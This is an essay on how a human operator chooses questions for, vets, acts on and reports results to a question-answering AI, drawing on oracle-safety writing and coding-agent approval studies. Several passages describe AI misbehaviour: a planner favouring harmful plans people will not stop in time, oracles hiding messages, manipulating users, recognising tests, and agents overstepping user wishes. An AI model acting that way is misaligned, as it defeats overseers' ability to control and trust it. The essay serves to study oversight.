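# The human operator's roles around a question-answering AI: choosing questions, vetting answers, acting on them and reporting results

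## The person in the loop of a question-answering AI

A question-answering AI takes in a question and returns an answer. Any further effect it has comes through the person who asked. This person, the operator (who may in practice be several people), chooses the question, decides whether to trust the answer, acts on it and sees how that turns out. Writers on AI safety have long been interested in such systems because they look safer than systems that act for themselves, and much of that safety depends on the operator. Software can now do every part of the operator's job. The effect of this depends on which part it takes over, so it helps to separate the parts first.

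### Oracles, tools and agents

A question-answering AI is usually called an oracle. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The definition does not limit how capable the system is or what people may ask it. It includes a chatbot that can only print text to a screen. An agent also takes actions itself, such as sending an email or running a command.

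Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the contrast more sharply in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The text survives as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He describes two programs that share their first step, which is to calculate the action that would score highest on some measure, given the data at hand. They part ways at the second step. A tool summarises the calculation for its user: the best action, what it would probably lead to, and what else scored well. An agent executes the action. Let X be the available actions, D the data, F a function that predicts the outcome of an action, and U a function that scores outcomes. Then:

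```
x* = the action x in X with the highest U(F(x, D))

tool:    report(x*)
agent:   execute(x*)
```

Karnofsky's favourite example was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one, and leaves the driving to the driver.

Holden Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles. The oracles he had read about were AIs with goals of their own that people kept confined, whereas a tool in his sense has no goals and so no motive to deceive anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, still classed tools as oracles, calling them "non-self-modifying planning Oracles" in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). The dispute matters a good deal for whether the answers are honest, but less for the operator's job, which is the same in both cases, so "oracle" here covers both.

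In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Armstrong argued that reading the planner's report gives a person little protection, assuming the planner is far more intelligent than its user. A dangerous plan would look like a list of emails to send, laboratories to fund and commands to type, and the reader would depend on the machine's own summary to understand their combined effect. But he found that it does matter who carries out the plan. If the plan is to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on, an agent could carry it out to the end, while people would get suspicious after the second death and stop. Armstrong concluded that a planner that takes human reactions into account would therefore favour plans nobody wants to stop until it is too late. Still, his example places part of the operator's value in doing the work herself, a step at a time, as well as in reading the proposal.

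### Tallinn's main loop

Karnofsky had put the tool idea a year earlier to Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype and a supporter of the institute. Their correspondence, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), opens with a phone call on 10 May. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could predict the effects of different actions should not simply report its predictions. Tallinn's first worry was that the calculation itself might have side effects, such as the computer seizing more hardware to work out the answer. An operator could not prevent that harm, because it would happen before there was an answer to check.

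Three days later he raised a different problem. Even a perfectly passive oracle, one that only answers questions, would be unstable, he wrote, because someone could connect a trivial "master" program to it. His example was a program that repeatedly asks the oracle which packets of data to send to the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Karnofsky agreed that such a system would be enormously dangerous, though mainly because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He was less worried about the master program. He replied that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

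On 25 May Tallinn turned the point into a direct question. He borrowed a classification from Bostrom, in which oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Would Karnofsky agree that it was rather trivial to turn his tool into a genie or a sovereign by adding a "main loop" that uses the predictor to maximise some explicit goal? In the notation above, such a loop might look like this:

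```
repeat:
    x* = the action x in X with the highest U(F(x, D))
    execute(x*)
    D = D + what happened
```

Karnofsky's own sketch of a tool kept D fixed, so the loop adds two lines to it, one that acts and one that records. The loop also sets in advance what to ask for and whether to follow the answer, which a person would otherwise decide each time. Because these are the operator's duties, the loop is a scripted operator. Scripting a function means replacing the person who performs it with a program, a fixed rule or another AI.

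Karnofsky answered the next day, "Probably though not definitely," because a loop that could only send packets of data might accomplish less than a well-funded human with a working body. He was questioning how much the `execute` line could achieve and did not dispute the loop itself. A month later, on 22 June, he placed the disagreement elsewhere, writing that software remains a partner to humans until people decide to connect it to something that acts, which they do not do until they are very confident that it is safe.

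This was a forecast about how people would behave. Tallinn expected the opposite, partly because rival groups would want to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a human. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky did allow for a gradual version, in which developers would let a tool gather more of its own data by dropping particular human reviews once those steps had proved reliable. But his first forecast has held up poorly for today's systems. Many reasonable people have found the hook-up both easy and tempting, and several of their designs appear below.

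### One cycle, six arrows

For example, an engineer at an online shop whose order database has become slow might describe the symptoms to a chatbot and ask for the cause. The chatbot has no access to the company's machines. It answers that the database reads the whole orders table every time a customer opens their account page, and it gives her a command to build an index, a sorted lookup structure that makes the full read unnecessary.

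She reads the command before running anything. In PostgreSQL, the database program the shop uses, an ordinary index build blocks changes to the table until it finishes, so the shop couldn't take new orders. She rejects the command and explains why. The chatbot's second answer contains a variant that builds the index without blocking changes. She runs it, sees the page's response time fall from four seconds to a third of a second, and reports the result to the chatbot.

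She has gone round the same cycle twice. With t as the number of the round, each pass has six arrows:

- h(t) → q(t): the history so far leads to a question.
- q(t) → a(t): the question leads to an answer.
- a(t) → v(t): the answer leads to a verdict, accept or reject.
- v(t) → x(t): the verdict leads to an action, or to none if the verdict was reject.
- x(t) → r(t): the action leads to a result.
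- r(t) → h(t+1): the result joins the history, and the next round starts from there.

Four of these arrows initially represent the human operator's functions: choosing questions, vetting answers, carrying them out, and observing results and feeding them back. The second arrow is the oracle's answer. The fifth is the world's response, since the database responds to the command in the same way whoever typed it.

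The notation simplifies two things. First, the verdict v(t) depends on the question, the answer and everything the operator knows, which can include facts missing from the chatbot's copy of the history. The engineer rejected the first command because she knew that the shop takes orders at that hour, a fact she had not thought to type in. Second, only the part of the result that somebody looked at joins the history. The engineer looked only at the response time, so if the new index had also nearly filled the disk, h(t+1) would not include that.

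The human operator can be replaced one role at a time. A harness, the program around a model, can run the model's commands and return the results to it in the operator's place.

| Arrow | What the engineer does | What can take her place |
|---|---|---|
| History → question | Describes the slow page and asks for the cause | An alert that sends a set question and the latest logs whenever the page takes over a second; after that, a standing "here is the output, what next?" |
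| Answer → verdict | Reads the command and turns down the one that blocks orders | A list of permitted commands, or a second model that reads the first one's output |
| Verdict → action | Pastes the command and runs it | The harness runs it |
| Result → history | Checks the response time and types it into the chat | The harness adds the command's output and a reading from the monitoring system to the conversation |

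With all four replacements in place, the shop has Tallinn's main loop. The chatbot is still the same program, taking in text and returning text, but the changes around it have turned it from an oracle into the core of an agent. The shop could also replace the human in only some of the four functions. In principle, each function can be human or scripted independently of the others, which makes sixteen possible arrangements. In a common one today, the engineer only vets actions. The harness prepares the command and shows her an approval prompt, which asks her to allow that one action before it runs.

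Published systems automate the operator's functions in separate components. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a design for handling faults in industrial plants, has software agents for monitoring the process, planning a recovery, turning the plan into control actions, simulating, validating and reprompting. Monitoring corresponds to observing results, and validation to vetting. The designers chose a different kind of program, rather than the language model itself, to do the safety validation.

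*Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) makes the opposite choice. A "supervisor" writes instructions for a "coder", reviews the code that comes back, and receives the error message if the code fails. Both are language models, and in the reference set-up both are Gemini 2.5 Pro under different instructions. The supervisor is therefore almost fully a scripted operator. Its vetting may not be worth much, because it is likely to miss the same errors as the coder.

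*PILOT in the Loop* (2026) goes further. Its supervising program chooses an objective for each worker session, sends guidance during the session and aborts sessions that are no longer useful. It also saves reusable lessons in the harness. A worker that needs help can pause and send the supervising program a question, so the reply also comes from software. Before the loop starts, the physics system still needs instructions from a human user, and *PILOT in the Loop* still needs a task from outside.

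### Two older models of the operator

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, divided the operator's job into parts long before chatbots existed. Two of their schemes appear often in current writing on AI oversight, though neither exactly fits the cycle of choosing questions, vetting answers, acting on them and reporting results.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sort what a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A system can automate each class to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The engineer's chatbot is highly automated in analysis but not at all in acquisition or implementation, since she gathers the readings and types the commands. Two of the operator's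 four functions therefore fit this scheme well, since observing results is a form of acquisition and carrying out actions is implementation.

Vetting is harder to place. It falls within the third class, at a middle level where the machine proposes and a person decides, so the scheme treats it as one level within a class, while the cycle treats it as a separate job. Choosing the question has no class, because the scheme describes only how a task is handled once somebody has set it. With an oracle, setting the task is a large part of what the human contributes.

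The other scheme is Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which he developed for equipment such as autopilots and industrial robots. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, summarise its five stages. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions, monitors the machine as it runs, intervenes when something needs changing, and learns from the outcome. A short loop runs from intervening back to teaching, and a longer one passes through learning to the next plan.

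Planning and teaching together come close to choosing questions. Monitoring, which happens during the job, and learning, which happens after it, cover observing and feeding back. A six-function version on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. The engineer asks the chatbot to do this diagnosis, so one of the human's duties in that list has moved to the oracle.

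Sheridan's list has no stage for carrying out the work or approving it beforehand, because his machine is already running and keeps going unless the supervisor steps in. An oracle's answer, by contrast, has no effect unless the operator acts on it. If the engineer goes to lunch in the middle of the job, the chatbot's command sits unread on her screen. The list therefore describes the operator's position after a harness has taken over the fourth arrow, and it suits coding agents better than oracles.

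Park and colleagues tested the fit by watching 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own tasks, then asking them to draw how they supervise. Sheridan's five stages became seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. In the last, developers turn guidance they keep repeating into something reusable. Two of the new stages resemble steps in the cycle. Review is vetting, but done after the work, and manual fix is carrying out, which the developer takes back when the agent gets something wrong. The sample is small, and the researchers showed participants Sheridan's stages before they drew, though they told them they need not follow them. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that his scheme is the right one, and the differences are more informative.

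Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that monitoring is the part of the scheme under most strain. They give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. She might as well write the messages herself if she has to check every one, but she will miss the one that mattered if she reads only periodic summaries. They conclude that her effective work shifts to specifying the task before the run and inspecting the run afterward. This problem hardly arises with an oracle, because the run stops at every answer.

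*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where people use an AI to get something done, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and step in to reduce its risks. In its hospital example, a radiologist reads scans with an AI's help, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The engineer with her chatbot works in both layers, and oversight takes her almost no extra effort because she cannot run a command without having it in front of her. Once a harness runs the commands, she has left the task layer. Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight does not arise incidentally and that an organisation has to assign it to someone explicitly, which installing a harness does not do.

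## Choosing the questions

The engineer with the slow database limits what can go wrong by choosing what to ask the chatbot. If she asks which of two slow queries to work on first, there are only two possible answers, and the worse one wastes an afternoon of her time. If she asks how to make the account page fast, the answer could be any command that PostgreSQL accepts, including one that deletes the orders table.

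Let A be the set of answers that a question permits, and L(a) the loss if the operator acts on answer a. However the oracle picks its answer:

```
loss ≤ the largest L(a) for any a in A
```

The bound doesn't depend on how the oracle chooses, so it holds whether the oracle is mistaken or trying to mislead. It assumes that the operator knows which answers are in A and how bad each would be, and that the answer has no effect unless she acts on it. An open question gives her no useful bound because A then contains every possible text, so all the protection has to come from vetting.

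*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) builds this restriction into the machine with a "low-bandwidth" oracle that can only pick from a limited list of permissible answers. Somebody still has to write the list, so the design is only as safe as the answers that person puts on it.

### Rules for asking

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended that operators ask narrow questions, and ask for predictions before they ask for solutions to problems. They also recommended that operators prefer answers they can check and solutions they can understand and reverse, and that they publish a list of their questions in advance.

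Narrow questions reduce A, and reversible solutions reduce L. If adding an index doesn't help, the engineer can drop it in a second. Deleting every order older than a year might speed up the page just as well, but without a backup she could never undo it. She also needs to understand the solution, because she can't estimate the loss from a command whose effects she can't follow.

A prediction is safer than a solution because it leaves people to decide what to do. If a chatbot forecasts that a database table will fill the disk by March, an engineer still has to choose how to respond. But people react to forecasts, and their reaction can make a forecast come true. If a widely trusted oracle predicted a run on a bank, the prediction could start one and would then count as accurate.

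The "counterfactual" oracle in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* deals with this by earning its reward only when nobody reads its answer. A program then compares the unread answer with what happened. The oracle gains nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast, because its answer has to be right about a world in which nobody saw it. This narrows the range of suitable questions. The disk forecast works well, since a program can read the disk's free space in March. Advice works less well, because nobody follows unread advice and there may be no result to score.

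Publishing the questions restrains the operator more than the oracle. If a hospital announces that it will ask only about drug interactions, outsiders who can see the log can tell that a later question about a competitor's finances is out of bounds. Publishing questions suits a laboratory that consults a powerful system a few hundred times a year. An engineer who types dozens of messages a day could at most publish a category such as "database maintenance", which can be interpreted broadly.

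*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reports that the same three authors also suggested mixing in test questions with known answers. The operator asks these only to find out how far to trust the oracle's other answers. The method fails if the oracle can recognise the tests.

### Questions a person could have answered

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a stricter rule, under which a question is safe if a human could find the answer without help from a superintelligence. His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. Both seem equally likely to work, so the scientist asks the AI which to try first. The answer fits into a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and bad advice would delay the cure by about three years. Yampolskiy argued that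 the AI changes only the speed of the work, not the outcome. He suggested that a group of experts could review each question before anyone asks it.

The engineer's first question passes this test because a competent colleague would find the cause within a day. Asking for the factors of a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes breaks Yampolskiy's rule, because no publicly known method would let a person find them on ordinary computers within a lifetime. Yet the answer needs very little trust, since a laptop can multiply the two primes and compare the result with the original number in well under a second.

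In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a genie that can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence, which settles the matter for any competent person who examines it. The user therefore doesn't have to trust the genie. Such a genie could be far more useful than an oracle that follows Yampolskiy's rule, because it could deliver answers that people would never have found.

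But checking an answer doesn't make it harmless. Numbers of this kind protect encrypted traffic, and if this one belonged to a bank, a thief could multiply the primes to confirm they were correct, then use them to impersonate the bank. Yampolskiy's rule does block that question, but because it is too hard, not because the answer could be misused.

His rule lets other dangerous questions through. A team of chemists could work out how to make a nerve agent without any AI, so the question counts as safe, and the AI would only save them time. But saving time changes the outcome when people are protected by how slow the work is. It also changes the outcome in the cancer example, since many patients would die during a three-year delay. The word "could" is also vague. Humans could answer a great many questions given enough people and enough decades, so the reviewing experts would have to decide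 how many decades to allow.

### How a narrow question widens

These rules apply to one question at a time, but operators ask questions in sequences. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20). At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character plan takes 8,000 such answers. No person would ask that many questions by hand, but a script could do it in an afternoon. An oracle that is rewarded separately for each answer gains nothing by spreading a plan over many of them. This is why *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* makes its safety claims conditional on the tasks staying "episodic", meaning that each answer is rewarded separately.

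In ordinary use, the questions drift simply because an answer suggests the next one. Some products make the suggestion explicit. In Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, the model predicts what the user would type next and shows it as dimmed text in the input box. Qwen Code's *Followup Suggestions* gives the example of "run the tests" after a bug fix, a sensible request that the user can accept with one key.

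An AI's goal could influence which questions it suggests. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an oracle with the goal of answering as many questions as possible might manipulate people into asking easy ones. Nothing indicates that Qwen Code does this, but a user who accepts its suggestions out of habit would be slow to notice if it did.

The engineer's own questions might widen over a few weeks as follows.

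| What she asks | What she still decides | What she leaves to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this query slow? | Which query matters, and whether to change anything | The diagnosis |
| How do I speed it up? | Which query matters | The diagnosis and the remedy |
| What else is slow? | That speed is the problem | Which query to look at next |
| Get the account page under one second. | The page and the target | Which queries to change, how, and in what order |
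| Keep the shop fast. | That speed matters | What counts as fast, what to give up for it, and when to stop |

Each request follows naturally from the one before and saves the engineer some time. Meanwhile, A, the set of possible answers, has grown enormously. Removing the product photos would make the shop faster, and so would switching off the fraud check at the checkout or deleting the old orders. She never ruled these out because none of them was a possible answer when she asked about the cause of one slow query.

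Someone also has to turn the goal "keep the shop fast" into particular questions, such as which pages are slowest and what changed last week. An agent does this itself, and each of its questions may be as narrow as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom would want. But the engineer didn't choose them, and she sees them only if she reads the transcript.

All this assumes that the engineer means well. As Karnofsky feared, a capable oracle helps whoever is asking, and narrow questions with checkable answers are as useful to a thief as to an engineer. Of the rules above, only the published list is meant to constrain the operator, and someone else has to enforce it. Having one person choose the questions and another approve the answers would also help, but it would mean paying a second person.

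### Who decides in coding sessions

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, measured how much of this choosing people now do. It analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It classed them as planning (such as choosing the task, the approach and what would count as finished) or execution (such as choosing which files to edit and which commands to run). Then it credited each decision to the user or to Claude.

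On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions, so people still choose most of the large questions. A typical session had about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, occasionally more than a hundred. If reading a file counts as asking what is in it, Claude asks several smaller questions for each one the user types. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

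Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. In these sessions, experts handed over the most work. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. A plausible reason is that experts can describe a larger task precisely enough for an agent to carry it out.

More expert users also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had reached the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, the verified success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Among these troubled sessions, 19% of novice sessions failed without producing a line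 of code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the type of user, but they can't establish that better questions caused the better results. The model inferred expertise partly from how precisely users gave directions and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a session that goes smoothly may make its user look like an expert. The gap between novices and everyone else is large enough that some of it is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

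The 70% figure has a different weakness, because a transcript doesn't show where an idea came from. If the engineer pastes in a ticket written by her manager or another chatbot, she appears to have made the decision herself. The shares are also simple counts, so deciding to rebuild the checkout counts the same as deciding to add a test. A reader of the transcript may also fail to list a decision that neither side noticed or mentioned, such as an agent skipping the fraud check to speed up the checkout.

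Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't see real-world outcomes, including whether anyone used the code. Human labels are a poor benchmark too, since many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably. The study also left out non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity and in which nobody is present to choose the next question. People's share of the planning across all use of Claude Code is therefore probably below 70%.

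### How software takes over the choice

Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, separates an AI's autonomy from its initiative. Autonomy is how large a task the AI handles independently, and initiative is whether it waits for human input or acts on its own. The ten actions per prompt are a measure of autonomy. Scripting the choice of questions adds initiative, since the AI can start work without a new prompt from anyone. For the shop, the change could go through these steps:

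```
typed:      she asks why the account page is slow
scheduled:  every night at 2:00, a timer asks which queries slowed down
triggered:  when the page takes over a second, an alert asks why
standing:   until the page is under a second, a second model says "continue"
proposed:   the model reads the code and suggests what to speed up
```

Between them, coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered all of these in 2026. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) presents the process as a series of steps for users, who first hand off checking the work, then the decision to stop, then the trigger, and finally the prompt. It advises them to look for a task in which they are the bottleneck and ask which part they could hand off.

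Schedules and triggers are the simplest to build. In Claude Code, a user can save a prompt that runs at set times, when another program calls it, or after an event on GitHub, a site where teams store and review code. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives an example that runs at 2 a.m. every day, takes the top bug from the team's list and tries to fix it. The user wrote that instruction once, but whoever ranks the bugs decides which one the agent works on each night. If customers can file bug reports, they are choosing some of the agent's questions.

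An alert can also carry text that an outsider wrote. Anthropic therefore labels text that arrives with a call as untrusted data, and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to. It also specifies that a prompt fired by a trigger can't serve as approval for anything Claude does during the run. This keeps choosing a question separate from approving what follows, since someone who set a question weeks ago hasn't agreed to tonight's answer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, separates the two less. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, Codex carries out scheduled runs without asking for approval if the organisation's policy allows that, and the user's settings limit what it may access or change.

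With a standing goal, the user doesn't have to prompt the AI after each turn. In Claude Code, the user types `/goal` and a condition. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a small, fast model then checks the conversation after each turn and judges whether the condition holds. If it doesn't yet hold, Claude starts another turn, using the small model's reason as guidance. That reason, such as "The page still takes 1.4 seconds on phones", is close to what the engineer would have typed next.

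The small model can't run commands or open files, so it knows only what Claude has put into the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a measurable end state, a stated way to prove it has been reached, and any constraints on what must not change. This resembles the old advice to ask narrow questions with checkable answers. A careful version for the shop would be "the account page loads in under one second in the test script, the number of orders stays the same, stop after 20 turns". "Keep the shop fast" has no end state, and its author would have to think of the fraud check in advance.

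Users can leave out the question altogether. If someone types `/loop` in Claude Code with nothing after it, Claude follows a built-in prompt. According to Anthropic, this covers unfinished work from the conversation, then problems with the current batch of proposed changes, then cleanup such as hunting for bugs. Claude may not start new initiatives outside that list, and it may push or delete something only to continue work that the conversation already authorised. It also chooses how long to wait between rounds, from a minute to an hour. Recurring tasks expire after seven days, which limits the damage from a forgotten loop.

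OpenAI publishes sample instructions for Codex that tell the agent, when the prompt is empty, to look for bugs in the user's last week of work. Codex can also draft the prompt for a new scheduled task, and so write the question it will answer on each run.

Google's coding agent, Jules, proposes tasks of its own. Kulkarni (2025) introduced the feature in *New updates make Jules a proactive AI partner*, describing an agent that would help "without being asked to". According to Google's *Suggested Tasks*, Jules scans code for the "to do" notes that programmers leave in it and suggests those it predicts it can resolve. The user clicks to start a task or dismisses it, and Jules uses the dismissals to adjust later suggestions. Google's *Continuous AI Overview* adds that each suggestion comes with a rationale and a confidence score, and that users can start several at once. In January 2026 Google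 extended the scan to look for slow code as well, according to Releasebot's *Jules Release Notes* (2026).

Google also advises users who get no suggestions to ask Jules to write new "to do" notes into the code, which Jules will then find and offer as tasks. The model has then written the questions as well as the answers, and the engineer accepts or rejects questions instead of choosing them, which is a form of vetting. She can easily turn down a poor suggestion, but if Jules never lists the missing fraud check, she will have to think of it herself.

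## Vetting the answers

The engineer can reject a bad answer only if she notices what is wrong with it. The index command she rejected was good advice except that it would have blocked new orders, so someone who checked only the diagnosis would have approved it.

### True, safe and asked for

Before acting on an answer, a vetter can ask whether it is true, whether acting on it is safe, and whether it is what the operator asked for. An answer can fail any one of these and pass the other two. Suppose the engineer asks how to speed up the orders database:

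| The chatbot's answer | True? | Safe? | Asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orders table needs an index. Here is the ordinary command to build one. | Yes | No, it blocks new orders | Yes |
| The disk is failing. Here is a command that reads its error log. | No, the disk is fine | Yes | Yes |
| The product photos are too large. Here is a command that makes smaller copies and keeps the originals. | Yes | Yes | No, it leaves the database as slow as before |

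Each check requires different knowledge. To judge whether the answer is true, she has to know how PostgreSQL finds an order. Whether it is safe depends on the circumstances, such as whether customers are buying things at that hour. Whether it is what she asked for depends on what she wants, which she knows better than anyone, even if she typed only part of it.

An answer can look right and still not be what the client ordered. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, gives AI agents real freelance projects, and people judge the results against a paid professional's work. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its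 actual 3D model of the room was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people judge safety. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment built for the study. Claude Code asked for their approval as they worked. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

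Anthropic tested the same commands on auto mode, in which an AI model reviews each action instead of the person. Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default for most subscribers. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat over a session, but the testers' fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

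The decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people who keep approving things stop paying close attention to what they approve (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). Some of the decline may have another cause, since testers who click through quickly are also more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

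Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less reason to read each command closely. The engineer would probably do better with a command that deletes her own shop's orders table, though how much better is unknown. On the other hand, Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, while the index command that would have closed the shop looks ordinary.

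Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the software rejected harmless commands during the experiment, which matters because a check that rejects everything would catch every harmful command. It also compared the two kinds of vetting in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work and habits as well as in who did the vetting. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, and these users had real work at stake.

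### What a second check adds

A cautious shop might want both checks, with the engineer looking at whatever the software lets through. The experiment's counts show how much she would add if she performed like the testers. Anthropic reports that the software blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the software allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
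|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Let s be the software's catch rate and h the share of the software's misses that the person catches. Then:

```
combined catch rate = s + (1 − s) × h
                    = 0.890 + 0.110 × (6 / 116)
                    = 0.896
```

The two checks together stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, against 89.0% for the software alone. The human check added six commands.

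If people's errors were independent of the software's, people would have caught 13.6% of the software's misses, the same share as of everything else, or about 16 of the 116. Chance alone would produce a shortfall as large as the real one less than once in a hundred such experiments. So the commands that the software missed also tended to get past people, perhaps because they looked more harmless. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a handful, one or two difficult ones could have produced the whole pattern.

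But even if the errors had been independent, the combined rate would have risen only to about 90.5%. The larger problem is that the testers caught so little. Still, their 143 catches would have covered all 116 of the software's misses if they had been on the same commands. A person with a poor overall catch rate is worth adding if she catches what the software misses, so it helps to give her something different to look at.

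### Plans and single permissions

Claude Code also asks users to approve plans, in which Claude describes what it intends to do before doing it. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

These rates measure how often users reject something, not how often they catch a mistake, and users could reject plans more often than single permission requests without being careless about the requests. Most requests concern routine commands, so approving 97% of them could be roughly right, and a user may reject a good plan because reading it gave her a better idea. But the tester experiment makes it hard to believe that people read single requests carefully. After 50 prompts, the testers rejected about 5% of clearly dangerous commands, not much more than the 3% of all requests that ordinary users reject. The two groups differ, but by then the danger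 seems to have had little effect on the testers' decisions.

A plan suits a human reader better than individual commands do. It comes once, before the work starts, and is mostly in ordinary language. She can check whether it matches what she asked for without knowing what every option in a command means.

This is where the software is weakest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The software missed 17% of them, or about nine, though 52 cases give only a rough estimate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. One user, for example, had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a batch of proposed changes to the code. The software treated this as consent to a force-push,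 which overwrites the project's shared history.

It would make sense, then, for people to vet plans and software to vet commands. But the agent may depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The engineer might approve a plan to add an index, and the agent might then find the disk full and try to delete some old invoices to make room. Only the software's check on individual commands could stop the deletion.

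### When people follow wrong advice

Researchers were measuring whether people improve on an AI's answers well before coding agents were common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 measured effects, the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, according to MIT Sloan's summary. Combinations did best on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content.

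The AI systems in those experiments are now old, so the average is mostly of historical interest, but the reason behind it still applies. Someone who vets an AI's answers improves them only by overruling the AI when it is wrong and leaving its answer alone when it is right. If the AI is usually right and the person can't tell when it is wrong, overruling it will do more harm than good.

A later paper, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), argues that people need a chance to learn in order to adapt how they work with an AI, and calls for experiments that include and test such learning. For example, an engineer who finds out which of the chatbot's commands later caused trouble could get better at telling when to overrule it.

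*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several newer medical trials that found much the same pattern with language models. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. In 2026 Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but doctors and AI together showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

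These averages can conceal automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, which are following bad advice, and errors of omission, which are missing problems the machine didn't flag. The engineer would make an error of commission by running a command the chatbot wrongly recommends, and an error of omission by assuming a command is harmless because the chatbot gave no warning.

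Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured errors of commission among 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions unaided. After answering each one, they saw the answer from an AI assistant called CORA and the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct, and could then change their own.

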